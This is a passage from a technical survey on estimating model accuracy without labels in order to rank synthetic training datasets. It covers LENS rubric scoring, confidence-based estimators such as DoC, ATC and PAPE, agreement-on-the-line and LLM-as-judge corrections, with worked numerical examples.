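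They also considered whether a Qwen rater might favour data written by Qwen models. Granite and Ministral raters still gave positive correlations on such data after normalisation, so LENS can work without a Qwen rater. A more direct test of this possible bias would compare a Qwen rater's scores for equally useful datasets from Qwen and from other models.

LENS is slower than an embedding distance. At Chen and Zhong's speed with a 32B rater, 32 candidates would take about 8 minutes, compared with 19 seconds for MMD on embeddings that are already computed. Each candidate has its own rubric, so the model must rate the real questions again for each one. Comparing a candidate of 1,000 questions with a reference sample of 30 requires 4,120 ratings.

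### Other ways to compare datasets with language models

Several recent methods also use language models to compare datasets, mostly for purposes other than choosing training data. Some of their steps could improve LENS.

One option is to check the rubric, because in LENS any difference that appears among 30 questions goes straight into it, even if it is a coincidence. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), a vision-language model suggests differences between small samples of two image datasets, and a second component tests each suggestion by scoring it against the full datasets. The baseline method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead lists differences between many pairs of documents, then summarises or clusters them to find the most common. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*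 (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions of how two models' outputs differ. An improved language-model method did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

Another improvement is to calculate the baselines from separate data. LENS uses the reference sample both to write the rubric and to set the baselines, so the rubric may fit those questions too well. *Amalgam* (2026) has a language model rate synthetic records for realism from 1 to 5, with similar real records for comparison. Its baseline is the model's average rating of real records used neither to generate the synthetic data nor as comparisons. With only 30 real questions, though, setting some aside would leave fewer for the rubric.

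*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) uses a language model's comparisons to improve synthetic data rather than rank it. The data are meant for training small models to catch off-topic questions and attempts to manipulate a financial company's AI tools. One language model writes examples, and a second must decide which of two messages is real and which is synthetic, so it can't call both real, as a LENS rater can. A third model uses the second's explanations to rewrite the first's instructions. On real messages labelled by people, training on the resulting data gave an F1 score of 0.66 for off-topic questions, compared with 0.45 for data written in a single pass. For manipulation attempts, the scores were 0.92 and 0.86. Making the synthetic messages harder to tell from real ones therefore seems to have made them more useful for training, though this is based on only two comparisons.

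Lakara and colleagues also tried to improve the second model's instructions, but the model began to judge whether messages were harmful instead of whether they were synthetic. All the synthetic messages were adversarial and all the real ones were harmless, so harmfulness separated them perfectly. A LENS rubric could similarly focus on a difference that doesn't matter, such as whether questions begin with "Could you please". But a team can read the rubric and delete such points before rating starts, which is harder to do with an embedding.

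## Confidence scores from trained candidates

A candidate's confidence score uses the outputs that a model trained on that candidate produces on the reference sample. Confidence scores can therefore rank a dataset such as SynSQL-Complex differently for different models, unlike scores computed only from the datasets.

### Calibration and average confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own chosen answer. The model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In symbols,

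P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the model's confidence.

If a model is calibrated on real inputs, its expected accuracy equals its average confidence. This gives the simplest estimate, *average confidence*:

AC = (1/n) Σ_i max_c p_c(x_i),

where n is the number of real inputs and p_c(x_i) is the probability the model gives to class c for input x_i.

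Suppose the company also wants a classifier that sends each staff question to one of four databases. The team trains it on synthetic questions, holding out ten for validation, and collects ten real questions. The classifier sends eight of the ten validation questions to the right database.

| | Confidence on each question | Average | Number above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (synthetic) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.90, 0.74, 0.64 | 0.90 | 8 |
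| Real | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.75 | 6 |

Average confidence predicts 75% accuracy on the real questions. This is probably too high, because the classifier is overconfident even on the validation questions, where its average confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 80%.

### Two ways to correct for overconfidence

*Difference of confidences*, or DoC, starts from the accuracy on source data and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

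estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence)
= 0.80 − (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.65.

The estimate is correct if the model is overconfident by the same amount on the real questions as on the validation questions, which is 10 percentage points here.

*Average thresholded confidence*, or ATC, counts confident answers instead of averaging. The team first finds a threshold t such that

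share of source items with confidence above t = source accuracy.

The estimated accuracy is then the share of real items with confidence above t. In the example, a threshold of 0.80 works because eight of the ten validation questions pass it. Six of the ten real questions pass, so the estimate is 60%. The method only requires that there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, in both the validation data and the real data. A common variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, Σ p_c log p_c, which uses the probabilities of all the classes.

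The same outputs therefore give estimates of 75%, 65% and 60%. The real questions alone aren't enough to determine which estimate is right, because no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift.

A team can also improve the confidences with *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The team chooses the constant that best fits labelled source data, and the model's answers stay the same. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, this step cut the error of average confidence from 18.1 to 6.0 points on natural changes to ImageNet photographs. But temperature scaling calibrates the model only for the source, and the calibration may not hold on the target.

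These formulas suit classifiers better than text-to-SQL models. A text-to-SQL model assigns a probability to each piece of a query, and their product is the probability of that exact query. Many differently written queries return the same result, so a low probability doesn't mean the answer is probably wrong. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, which use class probabilities, don't carry over directly to tasks with structured outputs.

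### Artificial and natural shifts

Guillory and colleagues introduced DoC in their 2021 study of 12 image classifiers, where they also found that domain classifiers were poor at predicting accuracy on natural shifts. For most scores, they fitted a line to some artificial shifts, then tested it on other artificial shifts and on natural ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

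| Method | New artificial changes | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop in accuracy | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence (no fitted line) | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | more than 9.2 |
| DoC with a fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 |

On natural shifts, maximum mean discrepancy had an error of 10 points. DoC without a fitted line, as in the worked example, had an error of 7.2 points. A version that used the change in entropy had an error of 7.5 points, even with a fitted line.

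Guillory and colleagues found that Fréchet distance tied for the best method on artificial shifts but did worse than averaging the model's confidence on natural ones. Likewise, a proxy that works on synthetic questions with added typing errors may fail on questions from staff.

The fitted line also depends on how the classifier was trained. DoC gave better predictions than average confidence for every classifier except one, whose training combined two methods of artificially altering images. Such training may make a classifier unusually good at handling the artificial changes used to fit the line, so the same fall in confidence would correspond to a different fall in accuracy on natural images.

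Confidence predicted accuracy very poorly on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that its creators chose because they fooled an ImageNet classifier. The 12 classifiers were on average 87 points less accurate on these photographs than on ordinary ones. Average confidence was off by 47.6 points and DoC by 38.9. Fitting the line to natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced DoC's error to 29.3 points, still far too large to be useful.

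### Inputs of a new kind

ATC was more accurate than DoC in most of the tests by Garg and colleagues. The errors below are in percentage points, after temperature scaling and with the entropy version of ATC. LIVING-17 groups ImageNet's categories into 17 broader classes of living things. A class can contain the same subcategories in training and testing, or entirely different ones.

| Test data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
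|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| LIVING-17, same subcategories | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, new subcategories | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

New subcategories more than doubled the error of every method. Garg and colleagues fitted DoC's line to shifts within the original subcategories and then applied it to new ones. This reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC still did better without a fitted line, with an error of 10.2. For the company, the equivalent of a new subcategory might be a type of question that no synthetic dataset contains. The team would know least about these questions, and its estimates for them would be the least reliable.

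### PAPE: recalibrating for the target

Even under covariate shift, a model that is calibrated on the source data can be miscalibrated on the target data. Suppose a classifier gives 100 validation questions a confidence of 0.80, and gets 45 of the 50 short questions right (90%) and 35 of the 50 long ones (70%). Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated at this confidence level. But if 90% of the real questions to which it gives a confidence of 0.80 are long, its accuracy on those questions will be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

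Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) corrects for this change in four steps. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues designed it in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2025) for models that choose between two classes using tabular data, such as census records.

1. Train a domain classifier on the source and target inputs.
2. Convert its probabilities into importance weights for the source items.
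3. Use the weighted source items and their labels to learn how often the model is right at each confidence level.
4. Apply this correction to the model's confidences on the target and average the results.

In the example, short questions get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and long ones 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The corrected confidence is (0.2 × 45 + 1.8 × 35) / 100 = 0.72, which matches the true accuracy. PAPE uses the weights only to correct the confidences, then averages them over the target's own inputs, whereas ordinary importance weighting would average the source errors directly.

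Białek and colleagues prove that the error of the expected accuracy estimate is no larger than the average calibration error remaining on the target. If the correction is perfect, the only error left in the estimate is sampling noise.

The tests of PAPE covered five prediction tasks with census data from all 50 US states, using 959 combinations of model and dataset. Each estimate covered 2,000 people. The 2024 version of the PAPE paper divides each error by the amount that accuracy would typically vary by chance in a sample of that size. On this scale, the average error was 0.99 for PAPE, 1.05 for importance weighting, 1.13 for confidence calibrated on the source, 1.18 for DoC, 1.58 for ATC and 1.68 for assuming no change. Chance alone would give about 0.8 if accuracy were stable, so PAPE came fairly close to the best possible result, though its lead over importance weighting was small.

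ATC did barely better here than assuming no change, although it was the best method in Garg and colleagues' tests. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) similarly found that average confidence beat more complex methods in many simulated covariate shifts, but that the best method depended heavily on the case.

PAPE isn't guaranteed to work if the correct answer for a given input changes, or if the target contains inputs unlike any in the source. It also has the problems of domain classifiers. If a classifier can easily separate synthetic questions from real ones, almost no synthetic question gets a useful weight. Białek and colleagues found that small samples made the estimates less accurate, even in a test with census data from California, their largest dataset.

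### When class frequencies change

Class frequencies often change in medicine, where a disease may be rare in one hospital and common in another. Suppose a classifier reads X-rays and detects a disease in 80% of patients who have it, but wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If 38% of patients in one hospital have the disease, 83% of the patients flagged there are ill. If only 5% have it in a second hospital, 30% of the flagged patients are ill. The classifier would give the same X-ray the same confidence in both hospitals, so confidence scores for positive results that are calibrated in the first are far too high in the second.

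*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on classifiers trained to detect three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, using three large collections of chest X-rays. Estimated accuracy was off by an average of 0.7 points on new images from the collection used for training and 5 points on images from the other two. The 5-point error is about as large as the gap between the best and worst datasets in the RingSQL experiments. These tests can't show whether the error would be similar enough across candidates to leave their ranking unchanged.

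They then changed the share of positive cases in one collection from its original 38% to values between 5% and 95%. All the methods were accurate near 38% and less accurate further from it. Treating positive and negative predictions separately improved estimates of measures that depend on how common the disease is, such as the share of flagged patients who are ill, but worsened estimates of measures that don't, such as the share of ill patients detected. Flühmann and colleagues recommend checking what kind of shift has occurred before relying on an estimate.

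In another experiment, they added white bars to the sides of some images, mostly those of ill patients, so that the classifier learned to treat the bars as a sign of disease. When they made the bars a less reliable sign, the classifier's accuracy fell. The estimates of its accuracy also fell, but by less than the accuracy itself.

This kind of error can be large in radar detection. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained eight detectors on recordings of the sea and tested each on 70 recordings from other times, when the waves reflected the signal differently. The detectors' confidence often stayed high when they were wrong. Zang and colleagues grouped the tests by true error rate and averaged the results across groups, so that severe failures had enough influence. On this measure, when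 the task was only to detect whether a target was present, average confidence was off by 32.2 points, DoC by 31.5 and ATC by 27.1. All three were least accurate when the detector performed worst. If the same holds across candidates, a poor candidate's score will be more inflated than a good one's.

Zang and colleagues' own method was off by only 3.8 points, and a version with a threshold by 2.2. It measures how far the detector's predicted class probabilities are from the class frequencies in its training data, and uses the difference as a sign of errors. This can only work if the true class frequencies stay roughly the same. If the true share of targets rose from 10% to 50%, a perfect, fully confident detector would get an estimated error rate of 40%. The method would therefore be a poor choice for hospitals where the frequency of a disease varies.

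### Why comparing models is harder than tracking one

Most of these tests evaluate a single model on many datasets. If that model is always overconfident by 20 points, its average confidence still rises and falls with its accuracy. But models trained on different candidates may be overconfident by different amounts.

DoC and ATC try to correct for overconfidence by measuring it on source data. But when the candidates are datasets, each model has its own source data, and some datasets are much easier than others. For example, candidate A might consist of repetitive questions from a few templates, while candidate B is more varied.

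| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own validation data | 98% | 80% |
| Average confidence on its own validation data | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Average confidence on real questions | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DoC estimate | 89% | 76% |
| True accuracy on real questions | 70% | 75% |

Average confidence and DoC both choose A. Its validation questions are so easy that the model is barely overconfident on them, so DoC corrects for only 1 point of the real 20-point gap. The team could instead validate every model on a mixture of questions from all the datasets. That would make the corrections more comparable, though the mixture could still be easier than the real questions.

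Deng and colleagues tested how well scores rank different models on the same unlabelled data. They used up to 270 models at a time, but the models in each test mostly shared one source dataset, which avoided the problem of easy and hard sources. On variants of ImageNet, DoC and ATC had average Spearman correlations with accuracy of about 0.94, compared with 0.81 for average confidence. On three harder collections, which included wildlife photographs and images of tissue that might contain a tumour, all three scores had average correlations between 0.55 and 0.57. On the tissue images alone, the correlation was 0.19 for average confidence, 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for DoC.

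Some of the good results may come from source accuracy rather than confidence. DoC and ATC both use each model's accuracy on the source data, and a model that is more accurate on ImageNet is usually more accurate on a close copy of it. Deng and colleagues don't compare the scores with a ranking by source accuracy alone, so it is unclear how much the unlabelled data added.

### Confident models that predict only one class

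High confidence can also be a sign of failure. A model that labels every X-ray "pneumonia" with 99% confidence is useless, but it has higher average confidence and lower entropy than a good model that gives some of its labels lower confidence. This failure, called *collapse*, can happen when training rewards confident predictions on unlabelled inputs, because giving every input the same answer is an easy way to raise confidence.

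One remedy is to combine confidence with *dispersity*, which measures how evenly a model's predictions are spread across the classes. *Information maximisation* subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction:

IM = H(average of p(x_i)) − average of H(p(x_i)), where H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c.

Another score, the *nuclear norm*, uses a table with one row of class probabilities per input. It is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure its size in independent directions, divided by √(min(n, k) × n) for n inputs and k classes. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the model is fully confident and predicts every class equally often. If all the rows are the same, only one singular value is nonzero and the score is lower.

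The next table compares two models on X-rays, half of which show pneumonia. The first model is calibrated and predicts each class half the time, while the second has collapsed.

| | Good model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on every image | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Average entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Information maximisation | 0.37 | 0 |
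| Nuclear norm | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Average confidence and entropy both choose the collapsed model, while information maximisation and the nuclear norm choose the good one.

In Deng and colleagues' ranking tests, the nuclear norm correlated with accuracy at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.76 for ATC, 0.75 for DoC and 0.66 for average confidence. It was also far better on the tissue images, at 0.77. It doesn't need labelled source data, which helps when each candidate has a different source.

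Dispersity becomes misleading if the real classes are very unequal. If 95% of staff questions concern one database, an accurate classifier should send most of them there, and it may get a low dispersity score as a result. On wildlife photographs, where some species are much more common than others, information maximisation had a correlation of −0.19 with accuracy, while the nuclear norm had a correlation of 0.88. But in a separate test that tracked one model, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many examples as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC remained reliable in that test, so a team that expects very unequal classes has reason to calculate both kinds of score.

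### Choosing checkpoints in domain adaptation

Developers face a similar choice in *unsupervised domain adaptation*, which trains a model on both labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. They must choose between many algorithms, each with its own settings, and between the many checkpoints that every training run produces. Researchers call a label-free score for making these choices a *validator*. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that entropy and information maximisation can serve as validators as well as training objectives.

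*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) points out that most papers on domain adaptation algorithms choose checkpoints using the target labels, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. Their published accuracies are probably higher than a developer could achieve. To compare validators on a larger scale, the study created 1,000,000 checkpoints from ten algorithms with 100 settings each.

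More recent medical results show how much accuracy a developer can lose by choosing without labels. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested 13 validators on brain scans and chest X-rays from different sources. Each of the seven tests had nine algorithms and 1,350 checkpoints per data split. The table shows the average balanced accuracy of the chosen checkpoint.

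| How the checkpoint was chosen | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using target labels | 92.4% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| DEV-N (best single validator overall) | 83.3% | 76.9% | 81.5% |
| Lowest error on source data | 82.5% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Information maximisation | 79.9% | 79.6% | 79.8% |

Entropy was not among the top five validators. The best one, DEV-N, also uses labelled source data, and it beat choosing the checkpoint with the lowest source error by less than a point. Of the top five, information maximisation was the best on chest X-rays but the worst on brain scans, and a developer without labels couldn't have known this in advance. Choosing by source error was possible because all the checkpoints shared one source dataset. With rival synthetic datasets, this method would favour the easiest one.

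Xiong and colleagues also suggest that a validator may give higher scores to algorithms whose training objective resembles it. An algorithm that trains a model to have low entropy will do well on an entropy score, whether or not the model's answers are right. Their own method scores each checkpoint by how well it agrees with the combined prediction of many others, and it reached 84.5%.

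## Agreement between models and with a reference model

A model can be confident and wrong, but when two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement scores use this fact to compare trained candidates on the reference sample. They need only the models' answers, so they suit text-to-SQL better than confidence scores do. A team can run two models' queries and check whether they return the same result, even if the queries are written differently.

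### Why disagreement can stand in for error

Suppose two classifiers choose between two answers, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With only two answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 64% + 4% = 68% of items. Other patterns of error give very different agreement rates.

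| How the errors overlap | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong on the same item | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 68% |
| Always wrong on the same items | 80% | 20% | 100% |

Agreement alone cannot show how accurate two models are, because two copies of a useless model agree on 100% of items. Disagreement does set a minimum on the models' combined error, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If two models disagree on 32% of items, their error rates add up to at least 32%, so their average error rate is at least 16%.

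Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, explain that to give the right error rate, a second "check" model must agree with the original model wherever that model is right and disagree wherever it is wrong. The two models commonly agree on correct answers because they learn from the same training data. But the check model often makes similar mistakes, which makes the estimated accuracy too high. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore train a group of check models, treat any input where the majority disagrees with the original model as a probable error, and train a new group to keep disagreeing on those inputs. Repeating this finds more errors. On wildlife photographs, the method reduced the error of the accuracy estimate by at least 70% compared with existing methods. However, a team would have to train new check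 models for every candidate.

A simpler method trains the same model twice with different random seeds and uses the disagreement rate as the error estimate. Suppose that for one kind of input, 80% of training runs answer A and 20% answer B. If A is correct for 80% of these inputs and B is correct for the rest, an average run is wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them, and two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The two rates match because the runs are calibrated, meaning that the share of runs giving each answer equals the share of inputs for which that answer is correct. If A is correct for only half of such inputs in the real data, the error rate rises to 50% but the disagreement rate stays at 32%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 18 sets of shifted images. The method's estimates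 were off by 14.9 points on average, the worst result among the nine existing methods compared.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted many models' accuracy on source data against their accuracy on target data. For many shifts between source and target data, the points fell close to a straight line. One could use such a line to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels.

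Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on new data, without labels for the new data. When accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows nearly the same line. Their method has five steps.

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on source inputs and how often they agree on target inputs.
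3. Apply the function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, to all these rates. This makes the relationship straighter.
4. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
5. Put each model's source accuracy into the same formula to estimate its target accuracy.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10 models, the agreement line had slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. A model with 95% source accuracy has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the formula gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%.

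If a is positive, this procedure always ranks models by source accuracy, and the unlabelled data only show whether that ranking is trustworthy. A second version, ALine-D, can change the ranking. It estimates the average target accuracy of each pair of models from how often the two agree on the target, then finds the individual accuracies that best fit all these averages. A model that agrees with the others less often than the line predicts gets a lower estimate. The table compares ALine-D's average error, in percentage points, with those of average thresholded confidence (ATC) and plain disagreement.

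| Test data | R² of the agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue images | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

Where agreement did not follow a line, accuracy didn't either, and ALine-D's estimates were worse. A team can check whether agreement follows a line without target labels, which is an advantage over confidence scores.

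The method can use checkpoints from a single training run instead of many separately trained models. Baek and colleagues got errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2 this way. But the two lines match only for neural networks, not for other models such as random forests. A theoretical analysis, *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), finds that the lines can have the same slope but different intercepts. In that case the accuracy estimates would be wrong, but the simple version would still rank the models by source accuracy.

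Another problem is that fine-tuned models may be too alike if they start from the same pretrained weights and train only briefly. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares ways of making them differ. Starting the final layer from random values was the only one that reliably produced the line, though combining models with different pretraining could also work. A company that fine-tunes one text-to-SQL model on five datasets would normally keep the pretrained final layer.

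The team's five models would also lack a shared source dataset. Even if the team used a mixture of all five datasets as the source, each model would have trained on a different part of it, and it isn't clear that the line would still hold.

### When the line is missing or slopes the wrong way

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement-on-the-line and nine other methods on 29 shifted datasets, with 1,444 trained models in total. Agreement's Spearman correlation with accuracy was above 0.7 on 20 datasets, the most for any method, and reached 0.99 on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images. But it was −0.64 on tissue images and −0.53 on chest X-rays, where a team relying on it would have tended to choose the worse models.

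Some of the failures seem to come from misleading shortcuts in the training data. In a collection of celebrity faces, most of the blond people are women, and models learn to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Models that learn the same shortcut make the same errors, so their agreement doesn't reveal them. For blond men, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.16. When Yu and colleagues tested single categories of images without a strong shortcut, the correlation stayed between 0.68 and 0.92.

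Adapting the models to the target can restore a missing line. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied methods that adjust a trained model on unlabelled target inputs in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*. One of them, TENT, changes the settings of a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. Before adaptation, models with 92–95% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored from 10% to 50% on images with random noise. Adapting them with TENT raised the R² of the accuracy line from 0.39 to 1.0 and that of the agreement line from 0.18 to 1.0. The average error of the accuracy estimates fell from 12.0 points to 2.3.

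Miller and colleagues' theory suggests why this works. They consider two classes whose features follow bell-shaped distributions, and classifiers that separate them with a straight boundary. If a shift multiplies the class means by α and the spread by γ without changing their directions, source and target accuracy fall exactly on a line with slope α/γ after the Φ⁻¹ conversion. Random noise changes the directions too. In the networks' last layer of features, adapting with TENT raised the similarity between source and target directions from 0.69 to 0.99 for the means and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances, where 1 means identical. The resulting estimates apply to the adapted models, so a team would have to deploy those.

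Source and target accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments with coloured digits, where colour is weakly linked to the label and some training labels are wrong. The models are then tested on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link to colour. Models that did better on the source also did better on the target when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. On satellite images, stopping training before the models had memorised the wrong labels kept source and target accuracy positively correlated. Synthetic datasets with many incorrect queries could create the same conditions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) argues that more training data alone is unlikely to help, because the new data will have the same biases.

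Even without a reversal, source accuracy may be a weak guide. *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2021) ranked 280 models that recognise the same person across different cameras. Accuracy on the source had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with performance on the target, compared with 0.82 for accuracy on PersonX, a labelled synthetic dataset that none of these models had trained on. Rankings were generally better when they came from datasets with a smaller Fréchet distance from the target. The company could similarly test its five models on public text-to-SQL questions that resemble its staff's and already have correct queries.

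### An outside model in place of labels

A team can also compare every candidate with one strong outside model, treating that model's answers as correct. This avoids the need for a shared source, but it favours candidates that make the same mistakes as the outside model. If the outside model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a candidate that answers them all correctly will score 90%, while one that gives the same answers as the outside model will score 100%.

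| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Errors | Independent of the outside model's | Include all the outside model's errors |
| Both right | 72% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Agreement with the outside model | 74% | 85% |

The team would choose B by a wide margin, although A is 5 points more accurate. B might be a model trained on synthetic data that the outside model wrote.

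Li and colleagues' method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), combines the outside model's predictions with the candidate's. For images, they use CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a written description such as a class name. FRAP first rescales CLIP's scores so that the resulting probabilities on the unlabelled images are as close as possible to the candidate's. For each image, it then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and scores how well the candidate's probabilities match this average. It turns these scores into an estimated error rate using a threshold set on labelled source data, as ATC does.

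For example, suppose a candidate gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, while CLIP gives 20% and 80%. The weights are 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53 for the candidate and 0.47 for CLIP, so the weighted average is 57% cat and 43% dog. The score is 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.56. If CLIP had given 80% to cat and 20% to dog, the score would have been 0.78.

FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average across the 18 test sets, compared with 6.7 for the next best method. FRAP was the best method on six of them. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence.

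Much of FRAP's accuracy comes from the candidate's own outputs and the threshold rather than from CLIP. Replacing CLIP with random probabilities inside FRAP gave an average error of 8.1 points, slightly better than ATC's 8.5, while treating CLIP's answers as correct labels gave 10.3. The candidate's outputs and the threshold have the same weakness as other confidence scores when each candidate has a different source. Li and colleagues measured errors in estimated accuracy, so their results don't show how well FRAP ranks rival candidates.

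### How a judge's mistakes change the score

For tasks such as text-to-SQL, the outside model can be a language model *judge* that reads each question and a trained candidate's answer, then marks the answer correct or incorrect. LENS instead uses language models to compare datasets.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes affect the result. Let θ be a candidate's true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. On average,

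judged accuracy = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, a candidate with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%. The measured gap between any two candidates is 60% of the true gap, but their order doesn't change, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every candidate.

The rates at which a judge accepts correct and wrong answers may differ between candidates. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both candidates. Candidate A has a true accuracy of 70%, and the judge accepts 30% of its wrong answers, so A scores 0.9 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%. Candidate B has a true accuracy of 66%, but its wrong answers are more convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them. B therefore scores 0.9 × 66% + 0.4 × 34% = 73% and ranks above A despite being less accurate.

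Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

θ = (judged accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With the right values of q₀ and q₁ for each candidate, this recovers 70% for A and 66% for B. If the team measures the rates on A's answers and uses them for both, B's estimate is 72%, which still puts it ahead of A. The team therefore needs human labels for some answers from every candidate, which it doesn't have. It could measure the judge's error rates on synthetic questions with known answers, but the judge may make different mistakes on staff questions full of company vocabulary.

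A team that can get some labels may do better without the judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, 200 labelled answers, half of them correct, give a 95% confidence interval about 16 points wide for candidate A, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of other answers. Labelling 200 random answers and counting the correct ones gives an interval about 13 points wide. If a judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, the correction can give a narrower interval than counting only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

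### Ranking language models without answer keys

Despite these problems, several recent studies have ranked models quite accurately without labels. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 language-model agents mark one another's answers. The average mark each agent received had a Spearman correlation with its true accuracy of 0.88 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 0.76 on school mathematics problems. Marks from other agents predicted accuracy much better than agents' marks for themselves, with Pearson correlations of 0.90 and 0.54 on TruthfulQA. The models may have seen these public benchmarks in training, which would make their marks more reliable here than on a company's private questions.

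*CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of judges from different companies. It ranked three models correctly and estimated their accuracies to within 2 points, though a random ranking would be correct one time in six. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) evaluates 11 search systems, using a language model to decide which documents are relevant. The model's labels ranked pairs of systems the same way as human labels up to 91% of the time for financial and general questions, but only 76–84% for biomedical ones. Many disagreements were between systems too close for the human labels to separate reliably.

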